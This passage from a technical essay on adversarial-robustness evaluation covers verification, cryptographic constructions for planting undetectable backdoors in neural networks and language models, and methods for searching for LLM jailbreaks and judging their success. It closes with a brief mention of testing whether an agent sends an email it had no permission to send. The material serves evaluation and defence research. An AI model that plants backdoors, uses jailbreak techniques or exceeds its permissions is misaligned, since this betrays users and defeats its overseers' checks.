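The miss rates of 11 to 43 per cent from Tjeng and colleagues are for PGD on networks with no component designed to disrupt gradients. Most of those networks had also been trained to be easy to verify, which leaves few units that can change state and makes the loss closer to linear within the budget. Marro and Lombardi's networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and without robust training they classified only 48 to 56 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Attacks can miss far more often when a defence masks its gradients. The original attack on defensive distillation, for example, had a miss rate of 95 per cent or more. A tester who assumes β = 0.1 for a new defence because PGD achieved it on a verified network is assuming that the defence doesn't mask its gradients, which the evaluation has to test.

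A better use of verification is to apply the new defence to a network small enough to verify and measure the attack's miss rate there. Carlini and colleagues propose this for defences in general, arguing that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too. If the attack misses many adversarial examples on the small network, its failures on the large one are weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist. A low miss rate is less informative, because masking may appear only in deeper networks or after longer training. The verifier must also be able to represent the defence, which is difficult for random transformations or JPEG compression.

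Researchers could also use verified networks to test the indicators of attack failure, but none of these comparisons reports indicator values. The two from 2017 predate the indicators by four years. Marro and Lombardi have published their true and attack distances in a dataset called UG100. Researchers could choose a budget, run PGD on the same networks, and use the true distances to separate failures on inputs that have an adversarial example within that budget from failures on inputs that don't.

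Suppose PGD failed on 100 inputs, of which 10 had an adversarial example, and an indicator triggered on 6 of those 10 and on 9 of the 90 robust inputs. Of the 85 failures where it did not trigger, 4 would be misses, or about 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all the failures. But the networks in UG100 have no deliberate masking, so I₁ and I₂ might rarely trigger on them. The test should therefore include some small masked networks. A distilled ReLU network would be suitable because a verifier can compare its logits directly, without computing the cross-entropy loss whose gradient vanishes.

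## When a failed search is a proof, and when no check can help

On some models, an ordinary gradient-based attack always finds an adversarial example if one exists, so its failure proves robustness without a separate verifier. On other models, adversarial examples exist but no practical attack finds them, and the usual checks don't detect this.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and picks a class by the sign of the score. Changing input i by at most ε changes the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the decision boundary is

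|f(x)| / Σ|wᵢ|.

With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a score of 0.7, this distance is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. At a budget of 0.1, PGD lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The score falls to 0.35, its lowest value in the allowed region, so the attack's failure proves that no adversarial example exists there.

The attack still has to be able to use the whole budget, so the number of steps times the step size must be at least ε. At a budget of 0.25 an adversarial example exists, but ten steps of 0.01 move each input by only 0.1, and the attack stops at the same score of 0.35. If the inputs must also stay between 0 and 1, some may be unable to move the full distance, and the nearest adversarial example may be further away than 0.2. PGD is still exact, because the best move for one input doesn't depend on the others.

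Drebin, the Android malware detector that Pintor and colleagues attacked by adding objects to apps, is a linear classifier. It describes an app by a list of yes/no features, and each added object switches on a feature and adds that feature's weight to the score. A tester can therefore add the five absent features with the most negative weights and recompute the score. If the detector still flags the app, no other set of five additions would evade it.

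Pintor and colleagues used PGD-LS, a gradient-based attack with a line search, instead of sorting the weights. If such an attack may switch features on by fractions that add up to at most five, the lowest score still comes from switching the five best features fully on. The fractions therefore create no false optima, and an attack that converges is exact. An attack that stopped early or rounded its fractions badly could still miss the lowest score. Pintor and colleagues neither prove that their attack is exact nor compare it with sorting, so the 58 per cent of apps still detected after five additions is strictly an upper bound, though it is probably exact.

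A proof by sorting would also cover only the attacker it describes. If one object required another, the five best additions might not fit within the budget, and the true robust accuracy could be higher. The proof would not cover an attacker who could also remove or disguise existing features.

### Losses with limited curvature

Neural networks aren't linear, but a limit on how sharply the loss curves can also rule out false optima. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed budget with a penalty for moving away from the original input x₀. With a squared Euclidean penalty, the attacker maximises

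ℓ(x) − (γ/2)‖x − x₀‖²,

where ℓ is the loss and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The condition is that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most some constant L per unit of distance. If γ is greater than L, the penalty bends the objective down more strongly than the loss can bend it up. The objective then has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches from any starting point. A zero gradient here proves that the search has finished, whereas in ordinary PGD it may be a sign of masking.

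A bound for one input follows from the same property. Suppose γ = 5 and the peak value is 0.2. Then every input x satisfies ℓ(x) ≤ 0.2 + 2.5‖x − x₀‖², so the loss is at most 0.425 within a distance of 0.3. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so there is no adversarial example within 0.3. Within 0.5 the bound rises to 0.825, which is too high to rule one out. The certificate from Sinha and colleagues concerns the population loss, which is the average over the data distribution when an adversary may shift that distribution by a limited amount. This average can be low even if some inputs have adversarial examples.

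*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), by Singla and Feizi, gives conditions under which the worst perturbation of a single input x₀ can be found exactly. Suppose the curvature of the margin between the true class and one rival is never below −c in any direction. Suppose also that a search for the lowest margin within a Euclidean distance ρ of x₀ ends at a point x* on the edge of that region. If the gradient of the margin at x* points straight back towards x₀ and its size is at least cρ, then no point in the region has a lower margin.

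To see why, let η be the size of the gradient divided by ρ. Adding the penalty (η/2)‖x − x₀‖² to the margin gives a convex function, because η is at least c. The gradient of this function is zero at x*, so x* is its minimum. Since x* lies on the edge, where the penalty is largest, no allowed point can have a lower margin. With c = 2 and ρ = 0.25, for example, the gradient's size has to be at least 0.5. If the margin at x* is positive for every rival class, the failed attack proves that no allowed point is an adversarial example.

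The tester has to establish L or c for the whole region. Sampling can't do this, because the sharpest bend may lie between the samples. CLEVER has the same weakness with gradients. Singla and Feizi derive curvature bounds for the network mathematically. This requires smooth activation functions, since the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. The bounds also tend to loosen as networks get deeper. A defence that masks its gradients by bending the loss sharply will have a large L or c, so the conditions will fail and the tester will have no certificate. The tester risks a false certificate only by assuming a small constant without deriving it.

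### Covering the region with failed points

A proof is possible without gradients if the tester knows a Lipschitz constant K, the most that the margin can change per unit of distance. Suppose every allowed input lies within a distance r of some tested point and the margin at each tested point is greater than Kr. Then the margin can't fall to zero at any allowed input, so no adversarial example exists.

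This method separates the two one-dimensional models from the first section, which PGD starting at 0.5 could not tell apart. The allowed region runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and K = 20 is valid for both models. Testing 0.34, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 puts every allowed input within 0.04 of a tested point, so the margin can fall by at most 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 between tested points. The robust model has a margin of 1 at all five points, so its margin stays positive across the region and no adversarial example exists. The vulnerable model has a margin of −0.2 at 0.66, so that point is an adversarial example. A proof with these five points requires a margin above 0.8 at each one, not just correct classification.

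The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With five points per input, a grid has about 10 million points for ten inputs and about 10⁵⁴⁸ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A coarser grid hardly helps, because under the ℓ∞ norm each tested point covers a cube, and a cube smaller than the allowed region can contain at most one of that region's corners. Since the region has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, any such grid needs at least 10²³⁶ points.

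A grid is practical to check only when it has a single point, x itself. CLEVER is based on this proof, which needs no attack and works if the margin at x is greater than Kε. Designers sometimes train networks to have a small K for this reason. But if the margin is slightly below Kε, the number of points needed jumps from one to about 10²³⁶. Exact verifiers avoid this on many networks because one calculation can rule out a large part of the region.

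### Why no fast method works on every network

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and m clauses, such as "a or b or not c". Deciding whether some assignment makes all the clauses true is a standard NP-complete problem. Represent each variable by an input that starts at 0.5, with a budget of 0.5, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. Two kinds of term encode the formula:

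- xᵢ + max(1 − 2xᵢ, 0) equals 1 if xᵢ is 0 or 1, and less than 1 in between.
- 1 − max(1 − a − b − (1 − c), 0) equals 1 if the example clause is true, and 0 if it is false.

A network with one layer of ReLUs can add up all n + m terms. If the model errs only when the total reaches n + m, it has an adversarial example exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. An attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed could therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

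*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem remains hard when every activation is a ReLU and adds a bound missing from an earlier argument.

Random restarts don't avoid the hardness result. Suppose a fast attack had at least a 1 per cent chance of success on every input with an adversarial example, whatever the network. Five hundred independent restarts would succeed with a probability above 99 per cent, which would solve NP-complete problems efficiently. If that is impossible, every fast attack misses more than 99 per cent of the time on some inputs to some networks. The same reasoning applies to indicators of attack failure, because a fast indicator that triggered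 on exactly those failures where the attack had missed an adversarial example would, together with the attack, efficiently decide whether one exists.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how common the hard cases are. On some networks, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier determined for every test image whether an adversarial example existed.

### Adversarial examples trained to stay hidden

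To test verifiers, Zhou and colleagues built networks with adversarial examples that strong attacks miss. Verifiers often run a quick attack before attempting a proof, so the test needed examples that such an attack wouldn't find. They trained 26 small networks on synthetic data with two classes. The inputs had 10, 25 or 75 values between −1 and 1, and the budget was 0.2 or 0.5.

For each network, Zhou and colleagues added a random perturbation, close to the edge of the budget, to each of ten inputs. They then minimised the sum of two losses. The first trained the network to misclassify the ten perturbed inputs, but only until the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made them easier to find. The second was adversarial training, which removed adversarial examples that PGD could find. Training against only the latest PGD result tended to undo earlier corrections, so they kept the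 perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data and trained on all of them.

They then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, which could use 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or up to 5 million steps per input. The inputs were far smaller than an MNIST image. The networks misclassified all 260 planted points, and in two cases also misclassified the original input. The attacks found no adversarial example for 206 inputs, about 80 per cent of those known to have one.

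The adversarial regions appear to be tiny. On two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured mean ℓ∞ distances of 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the planted points to the nearest correctly classified input. The first network has 25 inputs and a budget of 0.5. If its adversarial region were a cube reaching 0.00026 in each direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed region.

Zhou and colleagues didn't compute the indicators from Pintor and colleagues, but most of them probably wouldn't have triggered. Adversarial training tends to keep the loss smooth near the input, so there is little for I₁ and I₂ to detect. I₃ triggers only if the attack passes through an adversarial example, and running the attack for 5,000 steps leaves little late progress for I₄ to detect. The binarization test might also be easy to pass, because it plants its adversarial example in a new last layer that nobody has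 trained to hide it.

Exact verification can find hidden examples in principle, but verifiers found few of them within 100 seconds. Two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each gave false proofs of robustness for ten inputs that had hidden adversarial examples. Their agreement was weak evidence because both relied on the same software package, which made a wrong assumption about average-pooling layers. The package's developers have since corrected it. Kaulen and colleagues included a version of the benchmark in the 2025 verification competition, where any claim to have proved one of its properties probably indicates a bug.

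### Undetectable backdoors

A future attack might find the examples that Zhou and colleagues planted. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) make a stronger claim under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier to a company, which returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making small changes to it, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

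One of their constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that can check them but not produce them. The company adds a component that reads part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier and outputs the class specified in the message. Otherwise, the original model classifies the input. Writing a valid n-bit signature and the desired class into an input changes at most n + 1 bits. If these are the lowest bits of an image's pixel values, no pixel changes by more than 1/255.

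Even with all the weights, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find an input on which the original and modified models differ. So if the original model had no adversarial examples, every efficient attack on the modified model fails, even though it has an adversarial example near every input. The miss rate is practically 1. Indicators that use only the model's outputs can't help either. V(x), for example, depends on the loss at points the tester chooses, and the two models agree at all of them. Someone who inspects the weights may still notice the component that checks signatures, because the guarantee with visible weights covers only the search for adversarial examples, not the detection of tampering.

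A different construction prevents detection from the weights, but for a much narrower type of model. The network has one hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the first-layer weights gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest company draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of their sum, and so changes the predicted class. Telling these weights from honestly drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. This holds even if the bank sees the weights and the training data and verifies that the company ran the prescribed training algorithm, because the company tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give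 a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

This guarantee covers detection but does not make adversarial examples hard to find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder at finding adversarial examples. The same method must also work on honest networks of this type, because otherwise it would reveal which networks had been tampered with. Since a suitable attack would succeed on both, this construction is not an example of a model on which every efficient attack fails.

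Bogdanov and colleagues show how to tamper with deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The tampered networks are statistically so close to untampered ones that even unlimited computing power barely helps to distinguish them. The tampering plants pairs of different inputs with unusually similar outputs, and finding these pairs without the key is provably hard under standard assumptions. A PGD attack instead searches for a small change to an input that produces a new label, so its failure gives no information about such pairs.

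With the weights visible, the three guarantees compare as follows:

| Construction | Can an efficient tester detect the tampering? | Can an efficient attacker without the key match the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, any model | Possibly | No, if the original model is robust |
| Random cosines, one hidden layer | No | Yes |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, deep networks | Almost never | No, but these are pairs with similar outputs |

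Goldwasser and colleagues also consider an undetectable backdoor in a training method that otherwise produces perfectly robust models. Every efficient attack on the tampered model would have to fail, because no attack can succeed on the honest model and a success would therefore expose the backdoor. Inspecting the weights wouldn't help. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses cryptographic obfuscation to make backdoors undetectable in a wider class of models, even when the weights are visible. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that approach far from practical, and even its honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits.

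Some remedies don't depend on finding the backdoor. The bank can supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company used them, which blocks tampering with the randomness. Further training is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. They also propose averaging the model's output over random noise added to the input. The averaged output changes slowly as the input changes, so a small perturbation can't alter it much, however the company built the original model. The noise must be much larger than the company's perturbation, but too much noise makes the model less accurate.

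### Models that nobody built to deceive

The natural reply is that most developers don't want to hide adversarial examples, and experiments by Zhou and colleagues give this reply some support. They varied the number of stored perturbations across four settings, training five networks with one convolutional layer in each. None of the planted examples stayed hidden when training stored only the latest perturbation, which is ordinary adversarial training plus the loss for the planted points, or when it stored ten. Hidden examples appeared only with 100 or more, so even someone who wanted to create them needed a special method.

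That evidence concerns planted examples, which Zhou and colleagues could count. Their attacks also found nothing around the 260 inputs without a planted example, but the verifiers could prove only some of those inputs robust. On the networks with one convolutional layer, the best verifier proved fewer than half. The unproven inputs might have adversarial examples that nobody planted.

Training can also unintentionally hide adversarial examples from a weak attack, as with the network in Gomes's tests that resisted FGSM but not PGD. In adversarial training, the loss falls when the training attack fails, whether the adversarial examples are gone or just harder to find. This is a reason to test with attacks not used in training. An ordinary network still isn't comparable to one with a cryptographic backdoor, because nothing in ordinary training selects for a working signature scheme.

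How much these constructions matter therefore depends on who trained the model. Consider all the inputs with adversarial examples that a tester might face, and let q be the share whose adversarial examples someone has hidden so well that every practical attack misses them. If the attack's miss rate on the others is β₀, its overall miss rate is

β = q + (1 − q)β₀.

With β₀ = 0.05 and q = 0.01, β is about 0.06, so a failed attack multiplies the odds of robustness by about 17, compared with 20 if q were zero. With an untrusted trainer and q = 0.5, β is about 0.53, so a failed attack doesn't quite double the odds. A stronger attack can reduce β₀ but not q, so its failure can multiply the odds by at most 1/q, which is 100 in the first case and 2 in the second.

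## Failed attacks on language models

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful output. An adversarial example for such a model, often called a jailbreak, is a prompt that makes it produce that output anyway. A failed search for a jailbreak is usually weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier, because gradients are a poor guide for searching over text and researchers have not agreed on which prompts an attack may use. An apparent success can also be doubtful, because someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful.

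### Gradients and tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through an ordinary neural network. An attacker who has the weights can therefore compute the gradient of a loss with respect to each embedding e. But the attacker can't follow the gradient in small steps, because the points along the way are not embeddings of any token. The attack has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient only estimates what a swap to the embedding e′ would do:

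L(e′) − L(e) ≈ ∇L(e) · (e′ − e).

Suppose each embedding is a single number, the loss is e² − e, and the current token is at 0, where the gradient is −1. Two other tokens are at 1 and 2. The gradient estimate is that swapping to them would lower the loss by 1 and 2, but the first swap leaves the loss unchanged and the second raises it by 2. PGD on a pixel with the same loss would reach the minimum at 0.5, but a token swap cannot because no token is there.

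Some searches let the vector move freely and choose a real token only at the end. In the example, such a search could converge perfectly and still end with the loss it started with, because both of the nearest tokens have that same loss. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a text from the model's internal activations, one position at a time. For each position, it optimises a free vector until the search converges, then chooses a token and runs the model on it to measure the remaining error. A tester can then tell whether the failure came from the continuous search or from the choice of token.

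Using gradients can even make an attack less effective. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on a Llama model behind a filter that rejects improbable-looking text. Over three runs on 50 harmful requests, an attack that did not use gradients succeeded 88 per cent of the time. The same attack succeeded 43 per cent of the time when it used gradients to choose candidate tokens, with runs ranging from 4 to 82 per cent. They note that defences often have non-differentiable parts, which make gradients unreliable for choosing tokens.

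The loss is also a problem because no formula measures harm. These attacks instead minimise a substitute, usually based on a short target string. A prompt can reach a low loss without producing a harmful reply, or produce one at a higher loss. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this kind of discrete search extremely inefficient and close to random search. They also say that people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated methods do, whereas automated attacks were stronger against image classifiers.

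### No agreed budget

A limit such as ε = 8/255 makes sense for images because the correct label depends on the image. If an attacker turns a cat into a dog, the label "dog" is correct, so the attacker has to stay close to the original image. But harmful instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them. As Rando and colleagues explain, researchers therefore almost always let the attacker use any text, and some also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it.

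Without a budget, p in Bayes' rule becomes the probability that no text elicits the forbidden output. That probability should start very low, since most models still produce harmful output under attack. With p = 0.01, a failed attack raises the probability of robustness only to 0.02 if its miss rate is 0.5, and only to 0.17 even if its miss rate is 0.05.

If any prompt is allowed, some attacks succeed trivially. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful output but learns nothing new, and there is no accepted rule for excluding such cases. Researchers could set an artificial limit, such as a maximum number of added tokens, and study that problem rigorously. Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined problems for scientific work, though they acknowledge the view that the field is right to take on real, unbounded attackers. An attack that fails under a token limit is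 evidence only about attacks within that limit.

Published defences have often looked robust because the attacks used to test them were weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that existing kinds of attack are enough to expose weaknesses when testers adapt them carefully to each defence.

### The known-answer test of 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two leading automatic attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on three language models. The attacks could change up to 30 tokens to try to make the model output a toxic phrase. On Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time and GBDA at most 1 per cent. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were too weak to find the adversarial inputs that existed.

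To find out, they ran the attacks on problems with a known solution, an idea they took from Zimmermann and colleagues. They built the problems as follows:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put every possible sequence of N tokens in front of it, or a million random sequences if there are too many, and record what GPT-2 produces next.
3. Keep the text if the continuation is nearly always the same but occasionally differs. After "Barack", the model almost always produces "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text might lead to a closing bracket instead.
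4. Make the rarest continuation the target. The attack passes if it finds any sequence that produces it.

The exhaustive search has already found one such sequence, so every failure is a miss. The targets were harmless, and about one sequence in a million produced each of them. The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and the results are averages over eight sets of problems. Because the pass rates were so low, Carlini and colleagues also let the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed:

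| Tokens allowed | Pass rate of ARCA | Pass rate of GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

With the original number of tokens, ARCA's miss rate was 0.89, so a failure would multiply the odds of robustness by only 1.12. If one sequence in a million works, a million fresh random guesses would succeed about 63 per cent of the time, so a tester who could run the model that many times would have done better by guessing than by using ARCA.

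Unlike the binarization test, this test changes only the attacker's goal, not the model. Its weakness is that the miss rate for a rare, harmless token in GPT-2 may differ from the miss rate for a harmful reply in a chat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that the real problem is harder, since GPT-2 is easier to attack than a chat model. That is plausible, because ARCA's success rate on toxic phrases was up to 84 per cent on GPT-2. But a harmful reply could also be much more common than one in a million.

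Carlini and colleagues also attacked four models that accept images as well as text. PGD on the image pixels, with no effective limit on the perturbation, made every model produce the chosen toxic output every time. A continuous input could therefore push the language models inside these systems into toxic output. This doesn't prove that a text prompt could do the same, because text can produce only a small set of the possible embeddings. They conjectured that better text attacks would succeed.

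### What newer searches recover

The 2023 pass rates no longer describe the best available searches. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, set a different known-answer problem, in which the search receives a model's output logits and has to recover the exact input. They generated 1,000 random inputs for each length from one to ten tokens. On a small model trained on children's stories, their method recovered 79.5 per cent of them, about four times as many as the next-best method. Larger models gave lower overall rates, and length mattered a great deal:

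| Model | 1 token | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 85 million | 99.9% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 100% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

On GPT-2, the search missed 6.3 per cent of five-token inputs, so failing to find a match at that length would be strong evidence that none exists. At ten tokens, where there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs, it missed 99.8 per cent, so a failure would be almost no evidence. A miss rate for a text attack is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the length of the text searched.

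These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. Exact recovery is harder in that only one answer is correct, whereas any working prompt counts as a jailbreak. But a full set of logits guides the search far better than a target string does. For inputs of fewer than four tokens, recovery was above 94 per cent with all the logits but at most 16.7 per cent from the output text alone. Much of that drop may have nothing to do with the search, because different inputs can produce the same text.

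The experiment by Chen and colleagues also works as a known-answer test, although they didn't present it as one. Their strongest attack on the filtered Llama model succeeded on all 50 requests in two of its three runs. By their criterion, every request had a working prompt, so any failure by a weaker version of the attack was a miss. The version limited to 100 steps missed 12 per cent. Versions with a single deliberate fault missed between 57 and 92 per cent, so one fault was enough to make a vulnerable system look fairly robust.

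### Which indicators carry over

Several of the six indicators from Pintor and colleagues assume that the input can change by tiny amounts, although none is defined in terms of images. I₁, the check for missing gradients, still works on the embeddings and can reveal a filter or rewriting step that blocks the gradient. However, a nonzero gradient is less informative than it is for images, because it may be a poor guide to the effect of swapping a whole token.

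I₂ needs more changes to work on text, because it samples the loss very close to the input, and no other text is that close. For the malware detector that reads bytes, Pintor and colleagues sample embeddings and convert them back to bytes. They describe this as a minimal change, but it can disable the indicator. If neighbouring embeddings are 1 apart and the sampling radius is 0.001, every sample converts back to the original byte, so the loss never changes and V is 0 however rugged the loss surface is.

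Skipping the conversion avoids this, but V then describes points that don't correspond to any real text. The tester could instead sample random swaps of one token. A swap can change the meaning of a sentence, so an ordinary model might exceed the 10 per cent threshold, which would need recalibrating. A more useful test would compare the change that the gradient predicts for each swap with the actual change. In the example with tokens at 1 and 2, this test would show that the gradient's predictions are unreliable.

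I₃, which detects an adversarial example that the attack found but didn't return, also works on language models if the tester generates and judges a reply to each candidate prompt. This takes a lot of work, but checking the loss alone isn't enough, because the loss is only a proxy for harm.

The convergence check, I₄, also applies, but discrete searches often improve in jumps. If a search finds a better prompt on 5 per cent of its steps, it has a 60 per cent chance of making no progress in its last ten. D would then be 0 although the search was still working. The tester should use a longer window and not reuse a step count from an undefended model. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that GCG, a gradient-guided search, needed more steps and longer prompts as models received more safety training. If the number of steps is fixed, a defence that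 only slows the search can therefore seem to remove adversarial examples.

Transfer failure, I₅, may be the most useful of the six indicators for text. Many attackers have no access to the weights and must use a surrogate, and even those with access may attack the model without its filters. When Chen and colleagues optimised against the bare model and tested on the filtered one, the attack failed on 92 per cent of the requests. I₅ triggers on each of these failures if the prompt works on the bare model.

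A subtler mismatch comes from the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A search might choose the separate tokens "a" and "b", but when the tester submits the text "ab", the tokeniser may turn it into a single token, so the model receives an input that the attack never tried. In the same experiment, this fault alone led to a miss rate of 91 per cent. Comparing the model's output on the attack's own token sequence with its output on the retokenised text would reveal the mismatch.

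I₆ runs the attack without a budget, which changes little if the attacker may already use any text. The closest equivalent for a language model lets the embeddings take any value. If that attack succeeds and the text attack fails, the obstacle is probably the restriction to real tokens. If both fail, the loss or the optimiser is suspect. Removing the budget guarantees that an adversarial example exists for images, but some language models might be unable to produce a harmful reply. The test with rare continuations restores the guarantee by using an output that the model is known to produce.

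### Defences that use randomness

Some defences randomly mask or replace parts of the prompt before the model or a safety detector reads it. Chen and colleagues found that their attack left most of the deterministic defences they tested with a robustness of zero, but left three randomised defences with 62 to 88 per cent. They believe the true figures for the randomised defences are much lower, because the attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to change the meaning of a request. If they are right, the randomness mostly obstructed the search for adversarial prompts, as it did for image classifiers. They argue for this but did not find the prompts their attack would have missed, so it is unknown how much the measured figures overstate robustness.

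A proof can give a lower bound on the robustness of such a defence. Suppose the defence makes many copies of a request, masks each token with probability 0.9, and blocks the request if a detector flags more than 50 per cent of the copies as harmful. If the attacker replaces d tokens, all of them are masked with probability 0.9ᵈ, and the detector's input is then the same as without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the share of flagged copies by at most 1 − 0.9ᵈ. If the detector flags 95 per cent of copies of the original request, the share stays above 54 per cent when five tokens are replaced. With six, the lower bound drops to 48 per cent, so the proof no longer guarantees that the request is blocked.

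Chen and colleagues compute certificates for random masking and random replacement. With random replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o withstood any change to 2.02 tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama, the average was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a region added to the request. These guarantees hold no matter how well an attacker searches for adversarial examples. But they cover far fewer changes than the 20 tokens in the attack, and they apply to the detector's verdict, not the chat model's output.

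### When a success is uncertain

A tester can confirm a wrong image label by running the classifier once, but confirming a jailbreak requires deciding whether the reply is harmful. Researchers usually leave that decision to another language model, known as a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human ratings. The researchers ran five attacks on four models, using 100 harmful requests, and kept the replies that one automatic judge flagged as harmful. People rated 6,642 of these replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful.

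The raters marked 1,437 replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22 per cent of the flagged replies were rated harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, which contradicts its statement that the number of replies falls as the rating rises.) The raters judged whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work, so the share that could cause real harm is probably lower. The 22 per cent also depends on this mix of attacks and models, so it doesn't apply to judges in general.

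Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. One judge's accuracy was 45 per cent on unmodified requests to a Llama model and 58 per cent on those to a Gemma model. These results understate judges' accuracy on all replies, because the sample left out the easy refusals that the original judge had recognised. But flagged replies are the right ones to examine when measuring attack success, because an evaluation counts them as successes.

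The judge's errors can change which attack looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that people rated harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack called Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless replies will almost certainly include at least one false success, and a model that never complied would appear to fail on nearly every request.

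Let α be the probability that an evaluation reports a success when no harmful reply is obtainable, and let β be the probability that it reports a failure when one is. A reported failure multiplies the odds of robustness by (1 − α)/β, and a reported success multiplies the odds of vulnerability by (1 − β)/α. With β = 0.05 and a perfect judge (α = 0), a failure multiplies the odds by 20 and a success proves vulnerability. If α is 0.5, a failure multiplies the odds by 10 and a success by only 1.9. False successes can also push measured robustness below its true value, so it is no longer an upper bound on true robustness.

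Judges can also miss harmful replies. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge. The filter blocks what the judge would flag, so the defence scores almost perfectly, but harmful replies that both models overlook still get through. The human ratings can't show how often the judge misses harmful replies, because people rated only the replies it flagged. The corrected success rates therefore remove false successes but don't add the harmful replies that the judge missed.

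A second judge may not help much, because the judges in the 2026 study were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The study recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each has a 22 per cent chance of being harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 70 per cent with five replies and 91 per cent with ten. But a judge that misinterprets a request may make the same mistake on every reply, so human review of the flagged replies is safer.

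Judge errors also make the convergence check less reliable. Human ratings of harmfulness changed little as the attacks progressed, so a falling loss doesn't necessarily mean an attack is getting closer to a harmful reply.

Testers can avoid the judge by choosing a goal that a program can check. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* uses the word "purple" as the forbidden output, so a text search shows whether an attack succeeded. In tests of software agents, the tester can check whether the agent sent an email it had no permission to send. With goals like these, a reported success is certain to be real, and the only doubt about a failure is whether the attack missed an adversarial input that exists.
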